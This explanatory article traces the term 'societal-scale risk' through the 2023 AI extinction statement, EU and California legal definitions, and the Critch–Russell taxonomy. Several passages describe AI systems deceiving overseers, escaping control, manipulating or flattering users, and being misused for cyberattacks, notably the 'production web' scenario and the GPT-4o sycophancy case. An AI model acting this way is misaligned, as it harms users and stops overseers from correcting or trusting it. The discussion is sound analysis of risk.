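# "Societal-scale risks" from AI: the phrase, the 2023 extinction statement and the Critch–Russell taxonomy

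## What does "societal-scale risk" mean?

A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm to a whole society rather than to particular people. Specialists in risk management had used the phrase since about 2021, but it reached a wide audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that it should be a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

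In that sentence, the phrase refers to a class of dangers that includes pandemics and nuclear war, and the word "other" puts extinction from AI in the same class. CAIS also uses the phrase to describe its mission. About two weeks after the statement, Critch and Russell (2023), two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published *TASRA* ("a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"), a taxonomy meant to sort every way in which AI could do harm on that scale. *TASRA* defines the phrase, but the statement and CAIS's description of its mission do not.

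### What CAIS counts

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022, and Hendrycks, a computer scientist, directs it. The organisation does technical and conceptual research, runs a computing cluster for AI safety researchers and teaches courses. On its home page in November 2026, CAIS said its mission was to "reduce societal-scale risks associated with AI" through its own research, by helping the field of safety researchers to grow and by promoting safety standards.

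When the statement came out, Hendrycks wrote that there were "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", in an email that CBS News quoted in *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics*. Malicious actors might use AI to design bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. They might also release a rogue AI that tries to harm people and that, if capable enough, could endanger "society as a whole". In his remaining example, people gradually hand parts of the economy over to AI to stay competitive, and come to depend on it so heavily that shutting it down is "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible". Humanity could lose control over its own future this way without anyone dying, so the director of CAIS was using the phrase for more than extinction even while promoting a statement about extinction.

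A fuller list followed in June 2023. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the dangers into four categories according to where they start:

- Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm, through bioterrorism above all but also through propaganda, censorship and mass surveillance.
- The "AI race" is the pressure of competition, which can push militaries into automated warfare and companies into ceding control to systems that nobody has shown to be safe.
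- Organisational risks are accidents at the developers themselves, for instance when a company with a poor safety culture leaks a dangerous model or fails to stop its theft.
- Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control, perhaps because they pursue a flawed objective to an extreme or deceive the people overseeing them.

This scheme sorts risks by cause, with little regard for size, so mass unemployment appears on the same list as an engineered plague. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe their subject as events with "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people", which is about as close as they come to saying how large a harm has to be.

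That falls well short of a definition. CAIS uses the phrase on its home page in the banner, the mission, a course description and the summary of technical research, each time without explanation. It doesn't define the phrase in its long web summary of the four categories either. In that summary, CAIS says it wants developers to proceed slowly enough to bring existential risk down to a negligible level, such as "under 0.001% per century". That figure is a probability CAIS would tolerate, not a threshold for how many people a danger must threaten to count as societal-scale.

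This is workable for an organisation, which can judge each project as it comes, but less convenient for an outsider who wants to know whether, say, AI-written election propaganda is a societal-scale risk. It presumably is, because propaganda is on the list, but the outsider has to infer that.

### The line that Critch and Russell draw

Critch and Russell needed a firmer definition because their taxonomy sorts only cases in which AI has brought about harm at a societal scale. They define this as harm "on the scale of an entire society" and contrast it with harm to individual persons. But they also count harm to individuals and groups "when sufficiently widespread".

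The rider is important, as lead in food illustrates. Critch and Russell mention this example for a different purpose. The lead in any one meal is too little for a consumer to notice, but small doses can damage mental health over time. If enough people suffer that damage, the individual injuries add up to a societal harm, because institutions that rely on mentally healthy people start to fail.

Critch and Russell reprinted a chart of potential harms from AI systems, adding purple and orange annotations to the parts they regard as societal-scale. The chart came from the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), a first draft of voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2022. Their text picks out two entries: "societal harm" and harm to a system, for which NIST's example was "large scale harms to the financial system or global supply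 chain". The second entry broadens the idea of societal-scale risk, because damage to a supply chain affects people only indirectly. Chaudhari (2022), in *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks*, had already thought that "harm to a system" deserved particular attention because COVID-19 had shown the consequences of ignoring unlikely disasters.

The chart sets no minimum size for these harms. In the same draft, NIST said it was not prescribing risk thresholds and left them to the owners of AI systems, industries, communities and regulators. Critch and Russell adopted the chart's kinds of harm without adding a number, so what counts as "sufficiently widespread" remains a matter of judgement.

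The phrase had already been used in connection with this framework. NIST asked the public for advice in July 2021, and a group of Berkeley researchers replied with recommendations on risks to democracy, security, human rights and well-being, and on global catastrophes. CITRIS, the University of California institute that announced the reply, titled its notice *NIST's AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*. So from early on, the term covered both damage to democracy and global catastrophe.

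A year before the CAIS statement, Hendrycks and several members of that group wrote a longer document, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). It refers to "catastrophic consequences at societal scale" and offers companies a way to rate them. They took an existing NIST scale, which runs from "very low" to "very high" impact, and added factors that could make the consequences for society severe, including failures that strike several kinds of critical infrastructure at once, bias that affects a large fraction of a population, and systems built around badly chosen goals. They also noted, much as Critch and Russell later would, that risks to individuals can accumulate into a catastrophe. Their scale lists what companies should look for but doesn't set a number of deaths or a sum of money at which harm becomes societal.

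### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Writers on AI use three other terms for very large dangers, and each of them refers to how bad the outcome is. Extinction risk is the risk that every human dies. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects; Hendrycks and colleagues give a permanent dystopia as a case in which people survive and the catastrophe is existential all the same. Global catastrophic risk is the risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. (Some authors stretch this last term to include extinction, which makes it harder to tell apart from the other two.)

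An engineered pandemic as deadly as the Black Death would be both a societal-scale risk and a global catastrophic risk. Hendrycks and colleagues say the Black Death killed 200 million people, which they equate to four billion deaths today. Such a pandemic would not be an extinction risk, because billions would survive, and it would be an existential risk only if the survivors could never rebuild.

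At the less severe end, Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a real case of societal harm from automated processes. Stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, after which people stepped in and reversed the damage. None of the other three terms would cover an event this mild. A definition that includes the flash crash covers much less severe harms than the examples in the CAIS statement suggest.

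### Two terms that lawmakers had to define

Two laws impose duties on companies concerning large-scale risks from AI and specify when those duties apply, but neither uses the phrase "societal-scale".

The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of businesses that build on a model and pass it on. Examples in the Act's *Recital 110* include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic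 processes, and the dissemination of false or discriminatory content.

Systemic risk, then, covers similar harms to societal-scale risk, but only when they come from general-purpose models. A flash crash caused by simple trading programs would not qualify as a systemic risk, however large the losses.

The European Commission (2025) explained that, under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that the Commission can designate other models as well. This threshold determines which companies have extra obligations, but it measures the model rather than the harm, and the Act gives no figure for "significant impact". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that this approach builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, making systemic risk a flexible legal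 category. The criticism seems fair as a description, though some flexibility may be hard to avoid in a law about dangers that have mostly not happened yet.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package but kept the classification, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*, based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The copy of the article that the German data-protection firm DATUREX had online in August 2026 still has the threshold of 10²⁵.

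California's Senate Bill 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, does set numerical thresholds for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin law firm, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (text reproduced by AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations.

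There are further conditions. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

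The law still excludes some risks, including those from lawful federal government activity and from information that is already public in much the same form.

The figure of 50 is partly a product of the legislative process. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the figure as 100. Both numbers are tiny compared with the toll of a pandemic. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. If a frontier model gave expert help with such an attack today, the casualties would be more than a hundred times California's threshold, yet hardly anyone would put the Tokyo attack in the same category as nuclear war.

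California's definition of "catastrophic risk" also leaves out some of the dangers that most worry CAIS. The slow slide into dependence on AI that Hendrycks describes threatens all of humanity, but it may never produce a single incident that meets the statute's test. The legal term and "societal-scale risk" therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. The legal definition is unlikely to change soon. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement doesn't cover "catastrophic risk".

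## What did the 2023 statement say, and why was it worded that way?

The CAIS statement was written so that hundreds of experts who disagreed about AI would all sign it, which explains most of what it leaves out. It did not have to specify when a company's duties begin, as legislation in Brussels and Sacramento did.

### From a pause letter to a single sentence

In March 2023 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would stop the training of models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, but would not ban other AI research or systems already on the market. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, but few came from the leading AI companies, as Roose noted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,'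 Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause.

In its FAQ, CAIS credits David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, with the idea of using a one-sentence statement instead of a longer letter to draw a broader consensus. Krueger has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he "initiated" the statement. He also testified that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was a taboo topic, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

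The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave a similar reason in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, writing that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks from advanced AI. It hoped to make this easier by creating "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. An opinion is common knowledge when everyone who holds it also knows that the others do, so nobody has to fear being the only one to speak. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private.

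The statement needed many signatories to work, and Hendrycks thought that a list of policies would reduce their number. He said that pushing for a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also told Fortune that in a longer statement "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts. One was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had left Google that month to talk more freely about the dangers of AI. It then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, CAIS timed publication to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians and technology executives expected to discuss regulating AI.

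### Who signed and who didn't

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release. They included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, also signed. The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. The count had risen to more than 500 by the time of a later TIME profile, *Dan Hendrycks*.

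Neither number measures total support, because the organisers published only the names of people they considered notable enough. They thought a select list would carry more authority. They also confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

The absences drew attention too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. The best known of them was Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. (The Center's online list in October 2024 included two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science.) Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed the March letter but did not sign this statement. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, did not sign either; in *Existential Risk?*, he wrote that he respected some of the signatories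 but wanted a conversation about "realistic risks".

Critch and Russell both signed the one-sentence statement about extinction and, within weeks, published a taxonomy in which a stock-market crash counts as societal harm. They evidently saw no conflict between the two.

### The sentence, clause by clause

The statement begins with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", so anyone who signs it accepts that there is some risk of extinction to reduce. But it gives no probability or date, so people can sign it whether they put the chance at one in a hundred this century or expect extinction within ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic researchers in the field, signed for this reason. In Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, he called the statement "a tent large enough to include me" and said it sounds true whether one thinks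 the problem is more or less under control or expects advanced AI "to kill everyone by default".

The signatories also didn't have to agree on how extinction would happen. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, took "risks from AI" to imply an autonomous rogue agent, and objected that people using AI recklessly or maliciously would be dangerous much sooner. That is one natural reading, but the phrase could also cover extinction from a plague that terrorists designed with AI's help. Krueger told O'Brien that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk", though he thought extinction caused by out-of-control systems had historically been the most controversial kind.

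The next phrase, "should be a global priority", allows for other priorities by using "a" rather than "the", and it doesn't specify who should act. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would prompt others to think about policies.

Lazar and colleagues put more weight on the word "priority" than the organisers may have intended. They argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should shut down their data centres at once. But if they believed, as Lazar and colleagues suspected, that runaway AI was still some way off and depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, then harms already under way deserved more attention.

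Hendrycks rejected that choice. He told O'Brien that nobody was saying GPT-4 or ChatGPT posed such a danger, and compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. This seems a good answer to the demand for an immediate shutdown, since a danger can be years away and still need years of preparation. But it doesn't show how much work on present harms is worth giving up for that preparation, if a trade-off is necessary.

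The statement places extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them. Newspapers went further. Roose wrote that the signatories wanted AI treated as a risk "on a par with" the other two, and the Washington Post had "on par with nukes" in its headline. CAIS had given them some encouragement. Its press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and in it Hendrycks called for the "same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing the risks of nuclear war. CAIS was therefore arguing for something close to parity, but the signatories had agreed only to the wording of the statement.

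The statement ends with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The word "other" makes extinction from AI one societal-scale risk among several, so a reader can easily come away thinking about societal-scale risks in general rather than about extinction.

At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI could cause human extinction. Two days after publication, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had believed the statement meant the same. He would put all three dangers "in the same bucket", and he had thought that asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he conceded that he should have paid more attention to the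 word "extinction" and less to the comparison.

Schneier's interpretation is hard to defend as a reading of the whole sentence, because the opening words presuppose the risk he rejects. Still, he is a careful writer on security, and if he could misread 22 words this way, other signatories may have too. Meyer, a critic of the statement, also understood "societal-scale" to cover more than extinction. He argued that AI's risks "don't need to be existential" to qualify, and said he was more worried that AI would weaken social bonds and damage young people's mental health, as he believed social media had.

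### The missing example

Lazar and colleagues noticed that the statement doesn't mention climate change, an obvious candidate for a list of societal-scale risks. "Such as" introduces examples, so the omission doesn't imply that climate change isn't one of these risks. The omission still puzzled some of the statement's supporters, who debated it online after the release.

One of them thought climate change would have been a better comparison, because it was the one major risk the world was handling well. This commenter wrote that it would hardly be reassuring if governments gave AI only as much attention as they gave pandemics and nuclear weapons. Others defended leaving climate change out, arguing that far fewer actors were involved in advanced AI than in burning fossil fuels, that AI was still much less a part of daily life, and that in many scenarios an AI catastrophe would be abrupt, whereas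 climate change is gradual.

Commenters also suggested tactical reasons for leaving out climate change. Many potential signatories would have balked at placing extinction from AI beside it. In the United States, the left could have suspected that the authors didn't care enough about the climate, and the right could have concluded that AI risk was as fake as they believed climate change to be. All of these commenters were guessing at the organisers' motives, but the tactical explanation fits well with everything Hendrycks said about avoiding objections.

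Several people who work on climate change signed anyway. Bill McKibben, whose 1989 book warned of global warming, told O'Brien that the world had failed to heed early warnings about the climate, and that people would do well to think about AI before it was "all a done deal".

Leaving out climate change made the phrase easier to misunderstand. Pandemics and nuclear war both strike fast, so a reader who knows only those examples will probably picture a societal-scale risk as a sudden disaster. But the slide into economic dependence on AI, which Hendrycks described to CBS News that same week, is slow and has no single culprit, and in both respects it looks more like climate change.

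### Reception

Governments responded quickly but noncommittally. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said "we must first mitigate its risks" to seize its opportunities. Neither mentioned extinction in these remarks.

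One of the critics' two main complaints was that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. The linguist Emily Bender tweeted that people should worry about the "real harms" that companies and their staff were doing in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, told Fast Company that existing harms included job losses, copyright infringement and privacy violations. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* reported a sharper version from researchers and ethicists, who said the signatories had created many of the problems they were now distracting people from.

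The other complaint was that the statement served the companies whose leaders had signed it. Whittaker said she would know it wasn't "just theater" when those leaders quit their jobs and unplugged the data centres. The law professor Ryan Calo suggested that a focus on distant dangers could give OpenAI and Google cover to keep racing ahead. Lazar and colleagues feared that rules written for future rogue systems would entrench the industry's leaders, and warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru objected that warnings about AI's agency were coming from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies".

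Some circumstantial evidence supported the suspicion. Altman had recently told the US Senate that developers of powerful AI should need a licence, but he had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if it overregulated AI, though he soon backed down. In March, the heads of the AI companies had refused a request, made in an open letter, to stop training larger models. The sentence they signed two months later didn't require them to do anything, so their signatures are weak evidence that they were willing to give anything up to reduce the risk.

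But most of the signatories were academics, who had no AI company to protect. Supporters of the statement pointed this out at the time, and it considerably weakens the accusation of self-interest. One commenter replied that professors might have a subtler motive, since signing a warning about extinction is easier than changing research that contributes to more ordinary harms. That may be true of some, but it wouldn't explain why Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak about the danger. Nor do a signatory's motives determine whether the danger is real.

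### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hendrycks answered the distraction complaint by saying that bias, misinformation, cyberattacks and weaponisation were all important and urgent risks, and that societies could manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" This second point is partly a claim about psychology, and researchers could test it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. The two University of Zurich researchers ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance. They showed different groups news headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits, and compared how worried the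 groups were about different kinds of harm.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they had seen, participants generally worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Gilardi drew much the same conclusion as Hendrycks, saying in a University of Zurich release that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

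This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that frightening people about the distant future makes them forget the present. But Bender, Whittaker and Lazar were also worried about how legislators, journalists and funders use limited time and money, which a survey of the public can't easily measure. A senator may care about both biased hiring software and extinction and still have time for only one hearing. Reading a few headlines also influences people much less than years of coverage.

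In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argued that warnings of extinction had failed to produce sustained public engagement. Messages about everyday matters, such as jobs, relationships or mental health, raised people's concern more. They suggested several reasons, including that people tend to avoid thinking about death and find it difficult to connect human extinction to their own lives. If they're right, the problem with extinction as a public message may be that it moves people too little, rather than that it crowds out other concerns. CAIS, however, had written its statement mainly to get experts talking, which it could do without mobilising the public.

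### What later statements asked for

Later open letters gave up some of this breadth to make a demand. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead.

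The 2025 statement is also short, but it specifies an action, a target and the conditions for lifting the ban. Someone who fears extinction from AI but considers a ban unworkable could have signed the 2023 statement and would have to refuse this one. Others could support the ban because they think superintelligence would concentrate power or destroy jobs, without believing that it might kill everyone.

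The July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request is milder than a prohibition. It resembles the March 2023 letter more than the CAIS statement because it concerns the speed of development and asks a particular government to act. The companies' leaders had rejected a six-month pause in 2023, but by 2026 many of their employees wanted governments to be able to slow the work.

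## How do Critch and Russell sort societal-scale risks?

People could sign the CAIS statement without agreeing on how AI might lead to disaster. Two weeks later, Critch and Russell tried to cover every way it could, and sorted them by who would be responsible.

Critch and Russell wrote *TASRA* partly because other researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio in a Twitter exchange, had asked for a fuller account of the dangers. Critch also hoped to persuade a wider audience that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to look for risks.

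### Five questions about the creators

Critch and Russell borrowed their method from safety engineers, who use "fault trees" to check that they have thought of every way a system can fail. The engineer starts with the failure, divides the possible cases according to some condition, such as whether a particular part was working, and then divides each group again. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, the end points together cover every possible failure.

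Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability: whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. They chose this basis because they wanted a scheme that would reveal overlooked risks and suggest what to do about them. They admit that exhaustiveness alone is easy to achieve. For example, sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but teach nobody anything.

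Their diagram starts from the condition that AI has brought about harm at a societal scale, and then turns accountability into five yes-or-no questions:

1. Is some unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
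3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a government? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization; if so, it is Type 6, state weaponization.

### Harm without a single culprit

Type 1 is the most original part of the scheme. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had also distinguished deliberate from accidental dangers in an earlier taxonomy, but Critch and Russell objected that he assumed a single set of creators with a single intention. When many companies build systems for different purposes, there may be no single intention to examine.

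In one of their two stories about this type, a free algorithm predicts who will be arrested. Employers turn away the people it flags, some of them steal because they can't find work, and police using the same algorithm arrest more of them, which makes the predictions come true.

The other story, the "production web", is about all of humanity. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies turn it into "management assistants" that analyze a firm's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. One company then makes a version that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. At first, products get cheaper, life improves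 in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay.

Meanwhile, automated companies can strike deals faster with one another than with firms run by people. Companies that keep human workers can't match their prices, and eventually almost all of them close or automate. A group of automated firms in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and freight starts trading with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form the production web, a closed loop of companies that can supply everything they need.

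Each company in it pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals its software learned by imitating human executives. The companies leave few human-readable records, so auditors can't follow what they are doing. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't get past their defences. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen begin to run out. At best, people manage a coordinated shutdown and endure decades of hardship. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organise one.

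No company in the story wants this outcome, but none could have prevented it alone, because a firm that slowed down would have lost its business to the others. Critch and Russell compare the web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story and adds that when several governments require human oversight of major business decisions, other countries offer tax incentives to attract the automated companies, which bring in revenue but don't need schools or hospitals.

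The competitive pressure in this story is easy to believe, but the change from helpful to harmful is harder to believe, and Critch and Russell present their version as only one way it might happen. They argue that companies that don't need human workers or customers have no commercial reason to protect people. But companies also have owners, and the story works only if the owners have lost control or are too busy competing to use it. A sceptic could reply that software that ignores its owners' wish to stay alive is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users don't share, and that the number of companies is irrelevant. I think this is partly right, because obedient software would remove part of the danger, but competing owners might still order it to use up the water.

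Critch and Russell propose regulation to address Type 1 risks. They want governments to classify and test algorithms as they do food and drugs, and they suggest that companies could report their use of computing power much as they report their use of money. They also want one or more institutions to monitor how algorithms interact worldwide and judge whether people could still shut down the "algorithmic economy". They leave open whether a government agency, an international organisation or the public should do this. The proposal follows from their diagnosis, since no single company could see the whole pattern, but it would require more international cooperation than the characters in their own story achieve.

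### When one developer is accountable

Types 2, 3 and 4 differ in what the developer expected. In one Type 2 story, a company generates artificial hate speech to test its moderation tools, and the hate speech leaks onto the internet. In the other, an advice chatbot becomes so popular that whole groups of friends follow its suggestion to get away from sources of stress, and leave their jobs or colleges together.

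Critch and Russell propose that AI systems should predict their own effects, avoid large ones outside their intended area, and take account of how many copies are running. If a bot persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person gets a pleasant walk, but if a million copies give the same advice, the park becomes terribly crowded. Critch and Russell acknowledge that researchers had hardly tried methods of limiting impact in real settings.

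Type 3 covers products that their makers expected to improve society but that turn out to be harmful. An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about offending people, and it gradually spreads distrust. Similar software for diplomats settles small disputes but makes treaties so complicated that governments can no longer manage without the software. Both systems learn to increase their own use, which their makers mistake for evidence of benefit.

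For this problem, Critch and Russell suggest "assistance games", a way of designing an AI system that serves a person's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. The system learns about them from the person's behaviour, so deceiving the person would make its evidence less reliable. Critch and Russell also discuss the approach's limits. It doesn't settle what should happen when a product changes people's preferences, and its simplest form involves one person and one machine, whereas a society contains many of each.

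In the Type 4 story, a company automatically tests variations of its product and keeps whatever attracts more users. The system learns to make users cause problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the business is profitable, and an outside auditor can't understand the system well enough to find fault with it. Critch and Russell propose building systems that people can interpret and requiring companies to keep accounts of how their products affect users' well-being.

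### When someone wants to do harm

Critch and Russell give no full story for Type 5 because they think the danger is obvious. Someone could load a delivery drone with explosives, or alter a therapy program so that it traumatises patients. They suggest hiding a program's workings so that nobody can remove its safety checks. Their example is a tool that describes photographs but refuses to describe photographs of people. Cryptographers had developed a promising theory of how to scramble such a program without changing what it does, but in 2023 the methods were too inefficient for practical use.

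For Type 6, which includes war and oppressive law enforcement, Critch and Russell consider what computer scientists could do besides refusing to design weapons. AI might give countries less reason to fight by helping them negotiate treaties or share control of powerful systems. They call this a long shot but think the possible benefit makes it worth exploring.

The diagram's questions are about the intentions of an AI system's creators, but the text on Type 5 is mainly about people who misuse technology that someone else created. For example, a drone manufacturer doesn't become a criminal when a terrorist buys its product. This difference matters when classifying real cases.

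### Three real cases

Critch and Russell assign the flash crash of 6 May 2010 to Type 1, and the evidence mostly supports them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by two US regulators. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling about $4.1 billion of E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to match 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts at first, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders later worsened the fall by rushing to sell ahead of slower participants. The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Then an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices started to recover.

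The official report didn't name the fund, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), citing wide reporting, identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and hadn't meant to disrupt the market. Someone who still held it primarily accountable would move the crash to Type 2, because the fund evidently didn't expect its sale to disrupt the whole market.

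The trader Navinder Sarao also pleaded guilty to charges that he had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he didn't intend to fulfil, according to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) was more cautious, saying that his bogus trades "may have contributed". Type 1 still seems the best fit, since none of these parties could have produced the crash alone, even if one of them deserved punishment.

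OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had started flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably helped to weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check.

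It isn't clear that four days of flattery amounted to societal harm. If it did, Type 1 doesn't apply, because a single company was accountable. OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update", which points to Type 2. But if the technology is ChatGPT as a whole, the company surely expected a major impact, which makes the case Type 3. The incident closely resembles the email assistant story, because both systems learned from what pleased users at the time.

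A case for Type 4 would rest on what OpenAI knew before the release. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no specific test for it, and the users who tried the update liked it. That looks more like poor judgement than indifference. If a tester had shown managers that the model was encouraging dangerous decisions, the same release with the same effects would have belonged in Type 4.

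In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The company had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. This too may fall short of societal-scale harm, but misuse of this kind could reach that scale.

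The attack is Type 6 if the technology in question is the system that the hackers built around Claude. If the technology is Claude itself, its creator is Anthropic, which didn't intend the attack but did know about the danger. Anthropic had recently argued that AI models had become useful for cyber operations, "both for good and for ill". Following the diagram literally then leads to Type 4, willful indifference, which is an odd label for a company that had trained the model to refuse harmful requests and that banned the attackers' accounts when it found them.

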